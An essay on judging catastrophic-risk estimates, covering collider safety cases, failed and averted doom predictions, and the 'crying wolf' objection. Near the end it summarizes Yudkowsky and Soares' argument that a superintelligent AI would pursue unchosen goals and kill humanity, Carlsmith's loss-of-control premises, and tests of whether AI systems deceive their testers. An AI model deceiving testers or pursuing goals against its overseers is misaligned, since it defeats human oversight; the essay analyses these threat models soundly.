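Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Most physicists thought dangerous strangelets could not exist. Two groups also looked for evidence in space, where natural particles called cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

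Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%,

which is more than a million times their figure for the risk.

Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon as evidence because cosmic rays have struck it throughout its history. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were nearly certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would already have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), effectively zero. They wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

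But a safety case has to rule out small risks of disaster as well as near-certain disaster. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% (e^(−1)) chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk that small. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, suggests that Busza and colleagues overlooked this. After he criticised their reassuring comments, they removed the comments and said that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough alone.

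Kent's paper on careless risk assessment also contained an error. It doubled one of the probabilities it quoted from Busza and colleagues. The error went uncorrected for twelve years, until Kent fixed it in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked him about the figure. It didn't affect his conclusion.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started up the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. The main fear was that it would make a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions.

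In 2003 a CERN study concluded that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had ever observed. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper that called the existence of Hawking radiation an open question, although he later said that physics would have to be very strange for black holes not to evaporate. Within five years, new work had overturned one safety argument and weakened another.

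CERN's next review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied more on cosmic rays. It estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already repeated the LHC's whole planned programme of collisions about 100,000 times. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving extremely fast and might pass through the Earth. Particles in the LHC collide head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold it.

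Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difference by giving several arguments, each of which assumes that the one before it has failed:

- The black holes should evaporate almost instantly.
- If they don't, most of them should have an electric charge. The Earth or the Sun would have stopped charged ones made by cosmic rays, and both are still here.
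- If they somehow lose their charge, their growth depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain white dwarfs, which are very dense burnt-out stars that astronomers can still see.

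The two ranges in the last argument overlap, so they leave no gap for a dangerous black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), also by Johnson, the evidence from white dwarfs depended on eight stars with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

### How much several arguments help

If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a false assumption, the total rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth argument with the same assumption would barely reduce it. Kent warned about this in the Brookhaven case, where the evidence from the Moon and stars relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

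For black holes, one of these connections strengthens the safety case. A black hole would lose its charge through a process that depends on principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the black hole might not evaporate, but it would probably keep its charge, and the argument about the Earth and the Sun would still apply.

Reviewers can also share blind spots. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart in a test because of a simple design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed. If each review had an independent 90% chance of finding the mistake, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases, so the reviewers had probably made the same assumptions or checked less carefully than a 90% chance implies.

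At least four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN, and the review relied on a paper by one of them, Mangano. John Ellis, another of the five, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion" because he thought the evidence from cosmic rays would answer any new worry. He may be right about the physics, but a reviewer who expects to find no danger is less likely to notice a mistake in an argument for safety.

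Some criticism came from outside. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in 2008 that black holes might grow faster than Giddings and Mangano allowed, or be small enough to pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano answered the point about growth within three weeks. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the safety analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC, using an improved method to estimate how many black holes the Earth would capture. Checks like these reduce the chance of a mistake more than another review by the same people would.

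Ord and colleagues recommend having one team estimate the risk and another try to show that the danger is real. The teams would then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates.

CERN's own summaries became more confident without any new evidence. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The review that used their paper said "no conceivable danger", and the committee that approved the review wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Someone who read only the committee's statement would not have known that the argument might be wrong.

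### Choosing the risk if the argument fails

The hardest number to choose is P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues say few people would dispute that we know very little about its value for the LHC. The value should usually be far below 100%, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Their main example of a flaw in the Brookhaven case is that it does not account for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk to be tiny, and if Thomas is right, no correction was needed.

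If a safety argument is unsound, a natural estimate of the risk is the probability the assessor would have given without the argument, since discovering a flaw mostly returns people to the view they held before reading it. This prior is a personal judgement, but a rival estimate can sometimes replace it. For example, Fouchier's argument about influenza experiments might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, in which case Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 0.01% a year would apply. The risk would then be about one in ten million a year, roughly 3,300 times Fouchier's estimate.

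Ord and colleagues instead started from the level of risk people would accept. Suppose people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of destroying the Earth given an unsound safety case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good enough reason to believe the risk was that low.

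A defender of the LHC could argue that even if the white dwarf evidence is worthless, a disaster still requires suitable extra dimensions, black holes that don't evaporate, and black holes that lose their charge. If each of these has a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the risk is at most 0.1%, just under the limit. But Kent guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths from such an experiment. Using an average of ten deaths would lower the limit to 0.0015%, and the same defence would fail.

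The LHC's safe operation since then is only weak evidence about how large the risk was. Someone who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth would still have been 99.9% sure of surviving. Also, in some of the scenarios Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would take hundreds of thousands of years to do noticeable harm.

Critics say that this reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the one in a billion at face value, the total is still

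0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million ≈ 1 in 10 million,

a hundred times the report's figure. This is a good answer to people who doubt the formula, but it doesn't help with a badly chosen input. Anyone who assumes a 1 in 1,000 risk whenever an argument fails will get an alarming total for any danger that somebody can describe, however silly it is.

### Ranges and ratings of knowledge

An assessor who doesn't want to choose these inputs can give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 25% to 50% chance that an AI model produces false information. This range means the assessor thinks false information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than one head in one toss.

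In the original example, an assessor who won't estimate the risk if the argument fails must allow any value of P(X | not A) from 0 to 1. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, the total risk is then between one in a billion and 1 in 1,000. This range is honest but may not help with a decision. The finance minister considering a $1 billion safeguard needed to know whether the risk was above 1 in 10,000, and the range includes values both above and below that threshold.

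A range also doesn't show which of its values are more likely, and it can be wrong just as a single number can, as the range of 4 to 8 megatons predicted for Castle Bravo was. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, add that people can't give a meaningful range when they don't know the possible outcomes or what might cause them.

The risk researcher Terje Aven recommends giving a probability together with a separate rating of the knowledge behind it. Under a scheme he published with Roger Flage in 2009, assessors rate that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, based on factors such as their data and assumptions. As Wilson and colleagues explain, the rating doesn't measure how well the assessors did their work. A careful study of a hazard with almost no data would still be rated weak.

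Assessors can use the rating to warn readers without making up a number, but readers can't use it in a calculation. A minister can't tell from it whether "one in a billion, weak knowledge" is more worrying than "one in a million, strong knowledge". The formula allows that comparison if someone supplies the inputs. Suppose the argument behind the first estimate has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, the argument behind the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if either fails. The hazard rated at one in a billion then carries about nine times the risk of the other.

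An assessor can publish the numbers that went into the formula along with the rating. A reader who thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake is too optimistic can then change it to 1 in 100, which in the original example raises the total from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

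## How earlier predictions of catastrophe were made and how they fared

People who predicted catastrophe seldom published the chance that they were wrong. For six of the best-known predictions, we can identify the claim, the evidence for it, the date given, the level of confidence, what happened, and why. Most of the six are famous because the catastrophe did not come, so they can't show how often such warnings fail.

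### Certain disasters with dates

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Bible. The Book of Daniel says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean the destruction of the world by fire. He counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about restoring Jerusalem:

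2,300 − 457 = 1843.

William Miller expected the world to end between March 1843 and March 1844. After that year passed, his followers pointed out that there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, which moved the predicted date to 1844, and one of them settled on 22 October. Miller accepted the new date about two weeks beforehand. Tens of thousands of people waited for it, and nothing happened.

Anyone could check Miller's arithmetic, and his followers did find a mistake in it. But the prediction depended on what he thought the text meant, and no observation before the date could have shown that he had misread it. Correcting the year made the date more exact without making the prediction more likely to be true.

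The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow had far better grounds for the warning he gave in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech from December 1960. Physicists knew that plutonium was fairly easy to make, and he thought a dozen or more states could build bombs within about six years. He argued that if enough states had enough bombs, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He said this was certain to happen within ten years at most without an agreement to stop nuclear tests.

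China tested a bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years, but most of the other states he had in mind never built one. No nuclear weapon has exploded since he spoke, except in tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, and his defenders could say that this met his condition. However, the three countries kept testing underground, and the arms race he feared sped up.

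He was right that accidents could happen. In *Accidental War*, Walter Goldstein and S. M. Miller quote a newspaper account of a night in November 1961 when an electronic system failed at the American air defence command. For four minutes it seemed that the country might be under nuclear attack, and crews rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways.

Snow's mistake was to claim that statistics gave him a date. If each weapon has a fixed chance of exploding by accident each year, then enough weapons and enough years do make an explosion practically certain. But nobody can say how many years without a figure for that chance, and Snow gave none. Suppose the world had an average of 30,000 nuclear weapons during the 1960s, which is roughly right. For a 99% chance of at least one explosion in ten years, each weapon would need an annual chance r such that

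1 − e^(−300,000r) = 0.99, which gives r ≈ 1 in 65,000.

If r were 1 in 10 million, the chance over the decade would be only 3%. Engineers also reduced r by fitting locks and safety devices.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years, and India had just had two terrible harvests. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, and the world's death rate fell. Farmers were already planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

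Snow made a more cautious version of the same forecast that year. Time's *A State of Siege* reports that he expected large-scale famine "perhaps in ten years". He thought a "sea of famine" would surround the rich countries before 2000 unless three things happened, including rich countries giving perhaps 20% of their national product in aid for 15 years. Farmers in poor countries did learn to grow much more food, but rich countries never gave nearly that much aid, so on Snow's own terms the famine should have come. His caution made the forecast more reasonable, but he still underestimated how much food farmers could grow.

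### A model of the world

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a much more structured warning. It used a computer model of how population, food, industrial output, natural resources and pollution affect one another. In the model's "standard run", people carry on as before. Industry uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, has to spend more and more on extracting the rest, and shrinks. Food production and then population also fall, well before 2100.

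When *The Limits to Growth* doubled the resources in its model, pollution, rather than a shortage of resources, caused the collapse. In some runs with birth control, recycling and limits on investment, no collapse happened. The book warned readers not to treat any run as an exact prediction, but it also said that, without major changes, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century".

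People often say the book predicted that oil would run out by 1992. This comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, they last

T = ln(1 + rs)/r years.

For oil, s was 31 and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. The table also gave a figure of 50 years for five times the reserves. Neither figure was a forecast, since companies were bound to find more oil and higher prices were likely to slow consumption, both of which happened.

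The model was public, so critics could test it. Researchers at the University of Sussex reran it in 1973 and found that steady improvements of a percent or two a year in finding resources and controlling pollution could put off the collapse indefinitely. The predicted collapse therefore depended heavily on an assumption about technology, which is also where Ehrlich went wrong.

The date for the main prediction in *The Limits to Growth* has not yet come. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data were close to the book's standard run, but several of the scenarios are similar for their first few decades. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a Dutch sustainability researcher, compared later data with four scenarios and found that two fitted best, only one of which ends in collapse.

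### Smoke over Kuwait

The astronomer Carl Sagan helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. He and his colleagues published it in 1983 and wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait began setting its oil wells on fire. Sagan said on television that he expected effects very similar to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused crops to fail in Europe and North America the following year.

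He was more careful eight days later in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher. He thought the smoke might cover all of South Asia and perhaps 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere, and that a single night of frost could destroy Asia's rice crop. He was not certain of this, but thought it likely enough to affect war plans.

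His colleague Richard Turco calculated that the Middle East might cool by 5 degrees on average. Zimmer (1992) explains in *Discover* that even slight cooling of the Tibetan plateau might have stopped the monsoon, which hundreds of millions of people relied on for their crops. Other scientists disagreed before anyone knew the outcome. British and German teams expected local cooling and a normal monsoon. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 report in *Science*, Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said the worst plausible fires would produce pollution comparable to a bad day at Los Angeles airport.

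Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries. The smoke was thick enough to make parts of Kuwait up to 20 degrees colder than normal, but the monsoon still came. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke reported measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June. The fires gave off about a twentieth as much soot as in some worst-case predictions. The smoke was also paler than expected, and rain and cloud probably removed it within days. It never rose above 6 km, less than halfway to the stratosphere, where soot can stay for months.

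Sagan was right about how soot blocks sunlight but wrong about how much soot there would be and how high it would rise. He later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The scientists who expected less harm were more accurate, but Zimmer reports that they also got some details wrong, since almost everyone had assumed that the smoke would be black and repel water.

Turco blamed television for part of the damage to their reputation. In a short interview, he said, "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". The same can happen with any structured assessment, even one with carefully stated assumptions, if the public hears only the most frightening result.

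### The year-2000 problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have read "00" as 1900. Some people expected civilisation to collapse, but most of the officials responsible did not. According to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a US Senate committee predicted in March 1999 that Americans would face "a bump in the road", with no major or long-term breakdown of essential services. The committee was more worried about other countries, especially Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that governments warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia and brought home some of their embassy staff.

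*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. Medicare made some payments late, a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Americans had spent about $100 billion on preparations, and the committee judged the spending necessary. It had expected few problems in the United States but was surprised by how little went wrong abroad.

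Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the worldwide Y2K spending was unproductive or misdirected. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he complained that nobody had studied the problem scientifically and that many decisions relied on consultants who stood to gain. He also said that nobody had answered simple objections, such as the fact that many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they finished repairs.

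Defenders of the repairs reply that work done elsewhere protected countries that did little. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains that companies sent corrected software to customers worldwide. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, added that poorer countries relied less on computers, according to USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). An executive at the telephone company Bell Atlantic told Nextgov (1999) that the company's tests had found serious faults, though he had an interest in justifying nearly $400 million of spending.

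Bayes' theorem shows why the quiet New Year did not settle this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing it. After a quiet New Year in a country that made the repairs, the first figure becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly any change. A quiet New Year in a country that did nothing is much stronger evidence. If a serious problem had only a 10% chance of passing unnoticed there, the figure falls to 9%. But if corrected software from abroad and light use of computers raise that 10% to 60%, the figure falls only to 38%. Quiggin and his opponents disagree mainly about this last number.

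Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, so the tests are better evidence than the quiet New Year. They suggest that the fault was real and some repairs were needed. The forecasts of disaster in Italy and Russia were probably still wrong, and much of the money may have gone to fixing harmless faults. Donella Meadows, who had helped write *The Limits to Growth*, thought the experts had misjudged how critical the flaw was. She suggested that the economy might be less fragile than people feared, since small failures happen all the time and people have learned to cope.

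### Wrong or averted

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can later look exactly like a false alarm. To tell the two apart, somebody has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, and aircraft later found the most reactive chlorine where the ozone was missing. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals, chlorine levels eventually fell, and the ozone layer began to recover. Scientists had measured both the harm and its cause before the cuts took effect, so they have good reason to think the cuts prevented worse damage. The early computer simulations were badly inaccurate about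 the amount of damage, as Zimmer notes, even though the chemistry behind them was right.

Ehrlich cannot claim the same success, because he had said that no emergency programme could prevent the famines, and plant breeders had begun developing the new wheat more than twenty years before his book.

Nuclear war is harder to classify. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo, working from memory, lists it among the disasters that scientists warned of and global cooperation averted. Treaties and direct telephone lines between leaders probably helped, and warnings like Snow's may have encouraged governments to agree to them. But the world might also have been lucky, or the risk might always have been lower than Snow thought. Nobody can observe a comparable world without the treaties, so an assessor can't know whether to count the past 66 years as a failed prediction or a successful warning.

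### A correct warning that managers overruled

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for the American space shuttle. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. In July 1985 he warned in a memo that the company risked losing a shuttle and its crew unless it made the problem a priority. His managers set up a small team, and the flights continued.

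On 27 January 1986, temperatures were forecast to be below freezing for the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Managers overruled them. A joint failed to seal in the cold, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission on the accident published Boisjoly's memo in its report that year.

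Boisjoly named the part that would fail, explained how cold made it more likely to fail, and asked for a specific action. He did not claim the next launch was certain to end in disaster. Ehrlich sounded much more confident, so confidence was a poor way to judge which of them to believe.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million if the managers were right, and 39% if the engineers were. This long record makes it easy to judge which estimate was better, but nobody will ever have a comparable record for existential catastrophe.

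### Five points of comparison

Structured assessments differ from most of these predictions in how they deal with probability, mechanism, alternatives and error, and in how easy they are to check. But not every present-day warning is structured this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, every human will die. They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding or controlling the resulting goals, so a system much more capable than humans would pursue goals of its own, and people would get no second chance. They give no date because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than its timing.

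| Prediction | Probability or certainty | Stated mechanism | Alternatives considered | Allowance for error | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Near-certain | Divine judgement | None | None | By October 1844 |
| Snow, 1960 | Certain without a test agreement | Accident, folly or madness | A test agreement | None | By 1970 |
| Ehrlich | Certain | Population outgrows food | Three imagined futures, all with famine | None | By 1980 |
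| *The Limits to Growth* | Certain that growth would stop without major changes | Explicit computer model | About a dozen runs | Some changes to the inputs | By 2072 |
| Sagan, in print | Likely, not certain | Soot blocks sunlight | Larger and smaller spread of smoke | A sentence | Within months |
| Senate committee, 1999 | Some disruption likely | Computers misread dates | Different outcomes by industry and country | Backup plans | 1 January 2000 |
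| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near-certain if someone builds it | AI with goals nobody chose | Replies to objections | Very little | Only if someone builds it |
| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Six premises | High and low figures for each premise | A range from 1% to 40% | By 2070, some premises sooner |

The newer warnings improve on the older ones in some respects but not all. *The Limits to Growth* has an explicit mechanism and many scenarios, much as Carlsmith's report has an explicit chain of premises, but the book's main conclusion is as confident as Snow's. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their mechanism in far more detail than Snow did, but like him, they claim that disaster is almost certain unless people agree to stop.

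Sagan and the Senate committee score best in the last column because people could check their forecasts within a year. Miller and Ehrlich were also easy to prove wrong, because both confidently predicted disaster by a date that most of their audience lived to see. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 is harder to test, since it may still have been reasonable if no catastrophe occurs. The same is true of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. Structured assessments only partly make up for this by including claims that people can test sooner, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers.

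Carlsmith's premises also show how much confidence is needed to claim that an AI catastrophe is nearly certain. His original probabilities for the last four premises, which run from the difficulty of building safe systems to the final catastrophe, multiply to about 10%. To reach 95%, a reader would have to give the four an average probability of nearly 99%.

Yudkowsky rejects dividing up the argument this way because he thinks it invites what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". He could also say that Carlsmith's premises cover systems well short of superintelligence, and that people would have a better chance against those. Both points could justify figures much higher than Carlsmith's, but Yudkowsky would still need to explain why each remaining doubt is so small. If he only calls the whole claim "near-certain", critics can't tell which of the four steps to dispute.

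### Replacing one part of an estimate

Hobbs and Radke's measurements over Kuwait show how a structured estimate can change without anyone having to accept or reject all of it. Recent nuclear winter calculations had assumed that burning oil and similar fuels would supply about 34% of the soot in a nuclear war, and that on average 6% of the fuel would turn to soot. In two burning pools of oil, which resemble the fires in a nuclear war more closely than burning wells do, Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8%. Replacing 6% with the average of these, 2.2%, lowers the total soot by

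0.34 × (1 − 2.2/6) ≈ 0.22, or about a fifth.

Two fires are not much evidence, and smoke from burning cities would differ from oil smoke. But a critic can dispute each of those inputs separately and keep the rest of the calculation. Ehrlich's readers could not similarly substitute a better figure for crop yields and recalculate the predicted deaths.

An input to a risk assessment can be badly wrong even when everyone can inspect it. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of the computer chips built into machinery would fail because of the date change. By the last few months of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times less. Engineers found the mistake in time because they had the chips and could test as many as they liked. Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that humanity would permanently lose control is just as open to inspection, but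 no one can test it in the same way.

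## The boy-who-cried-wolf objection

When someone dismisses a warning because experts have cried wolf before, they may mean any of four things:

- earlier predictions of catastrophe failed, so this one will fail too
- nobody can ever show that a low probability was wrong
- repeated alarms use up the public's trust
- estimates of a risk shrink once somebody examines them

These claims need separate answers. A forecaster can lose the public's trust by raising a justified alarm, and a risk estimate can justify action even after it is cut by nine-tenths.

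### What a list of failed predictions proves

As *The doomers were right* recounts, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Daniel Jeffries argued for the comparison, and the blogger Scott Alexander argued against it.

Alexander objects that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. Someone else could cite tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little and which killed or poisoned a great many. To use such examples as evidence, a person would need to know whether false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and examples chosen to win an argument can't establish that. Alexander admits that he had enjoyed a similar argument from his own side, which was that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.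 This shows that an expert can be wrong, but it is almost no evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible.

A series of failed predictions is harder to dismiss than one. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor lists threats that the public has expected to destroy civilisation since the First World War, including bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI. Before 1914 such fears hardly existed outside intellectual circles, though some writers worried that Britain's coal would run out. He thinks there has been a steady demand for stories of technological apocalypse ever since, and that a new one becomes popular as the last one fades. If he is right, many people would be predicting an apocalypse today whether or not one was coming.

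Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and a catastrophic technology would cause popular alarm 90% of the time. If harmless technologies cause alarm only 10% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem an alarm raises that chance to about 8%. If they cause alarm 80% of the time, the alarm raises it only to 1.1%. Landau-Taylor's history can therefore make the alarm almost worthless as evidence. But it gives no reason to go below the original 1%, and it has no bearing on evidence that doesn't depend on public opinion, such as a laboratory measurement. He accepts this, and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He also agrees that technology's power to destroy has grown.

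Some of the predictions on his list were also partly right. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Bombers did burn whole cities in that war. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europeans, mostly with bullets and shells, and he counts Baldwin's prediction as a failure because civilisation survived. The warning could still have been useful to a Londoner who built a shelter because of it.

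### Ten failures in a row

A failed warning counts against the person who gave it only in proportion to the confidence they claimed. If someone gives ten independent warnings and assigns each a probability p of coming true, the chance that none comes true is (1 − p)^10.

| Probability claimed each time | Chance that all ten warnings fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
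| 90% | 1 in 10 billion |

Someone who claimed 90% ten times and was always wrong has no credibility left. Someone who claimed 5% has had an ordinary run.

Even so, ten failures are some evidence against the second warner. Suppose a listener thinks the 5% figure is equally likely to be accurate or ten times too high. Ten failures lower the chance that it is accurate from 50% to 39%. The chance of an accurate warner failing every time drops below 5% only at 59 failures.

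Miller, Ehrlich and Snow all claimed near-certainty, so their failures count heavily against them, but much less against someone else who gives a different hazard a 10% chance. The exception is a new warning that depends on an assumption that has already failed. Ehrlich's forecast and the collapse in *The Limits to Growth* both depended on technology improving slowly, so anyone who predicts a shortage today should explain why that assumption is safer now. When warnings share assumptions, ten failed ones may amount to only three or four independent failures.

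### The survivorship reply

The political scientist Ryan Briggs has pointed out that warnings about AI closely resemble religious prophecies in which superhuman beings end or transform the world. As far as anyone knows, such prophecies have always failed. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers that a successful one would have left nobody to record it, so doomsday preachers may be more reliable than the record suggests.

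This relies on the anthropic shadow, which Thomas gives good reasons to doubt. Even if the reply works for extinction, it can't explain why smaller disasters failed to arrive. Most people would have lived through Ehrlich's famines and remembered them. Suppose there had been a 50% chance of a famine that killed 500 million of the 3.5 billion people then alive. Weighting each outcome by its survivors, the chance of looking back on no famine is

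0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 6/7) ≈ 54%,

instead of 50%. Survivorship therefore accounts for almost none of Ehrlich's failure. The same is true of the lost harvests that Sagan feared in 1991 and the breakdowns that some people expected in 2000.

### Whether anyone can show a low probability wrong

Landau-Taylor also complains in Palladium that careful writers speak only of scenarios and models, so nobody can prove them wrong when nothing happens, while the public hears a much more definite story. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. *AI 2027* explained in a footnote from the start that 2027 was its writers' single most likely year and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032, but far more people see a title than a footnote. After many readers took the title as a forecast, *AI 2027* added a note at the top with the same explanation.

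For estimates of existential risk, the complaint is largely correct. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two views, one that the risk is 1 in 6 per century and the other that it is 1 in 1,000. After a century without a catastrophe, the probability of the first view is

(0.5 × 5/6) / (0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 999/1,000) ≈ 45%.

A safe century would lower the reader's confidence in the first view, which starts at 50%, by only five percentage points. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the six years since Ord published his estimate should have lowered it to 49.7%. If the risk also stayed the same in later centuries, it would take 17 safe centuries to bring that confidence below 5%.

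Surviving the century would be only weak evidence for an estimate of 1 in 1,000 over Ord's 1 in 6, because even the higher estimate gives an 83% chance of survival. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to draw that conclusion. Anyone who rejects Ord's estimate because it can't be tested has the same reason to reject a much lower one.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, suggests keeping detailed records of what each person or movement predicts and scoring the predictions. This would expose people who habitually exaggerate. It probably wouldn't settle how large existential risk is, because forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on extinction.

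Warners can also set a deadline in advance, after which the absence of the predicted danger should count against them. One advocate of AI safety wrote in early 2025 that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that her side cried wolf. This is much better than repeating "soon" every year. But the deadline only tests a belief about timing, since AI that arrived in 2040 could be just as dangerous.

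### How many false alarms are worth it

In a parable that circulates among people who worry about AI, a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, see nothing and call him an alarmist. When he shouts again the next day, some stay in bed. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats everyone.

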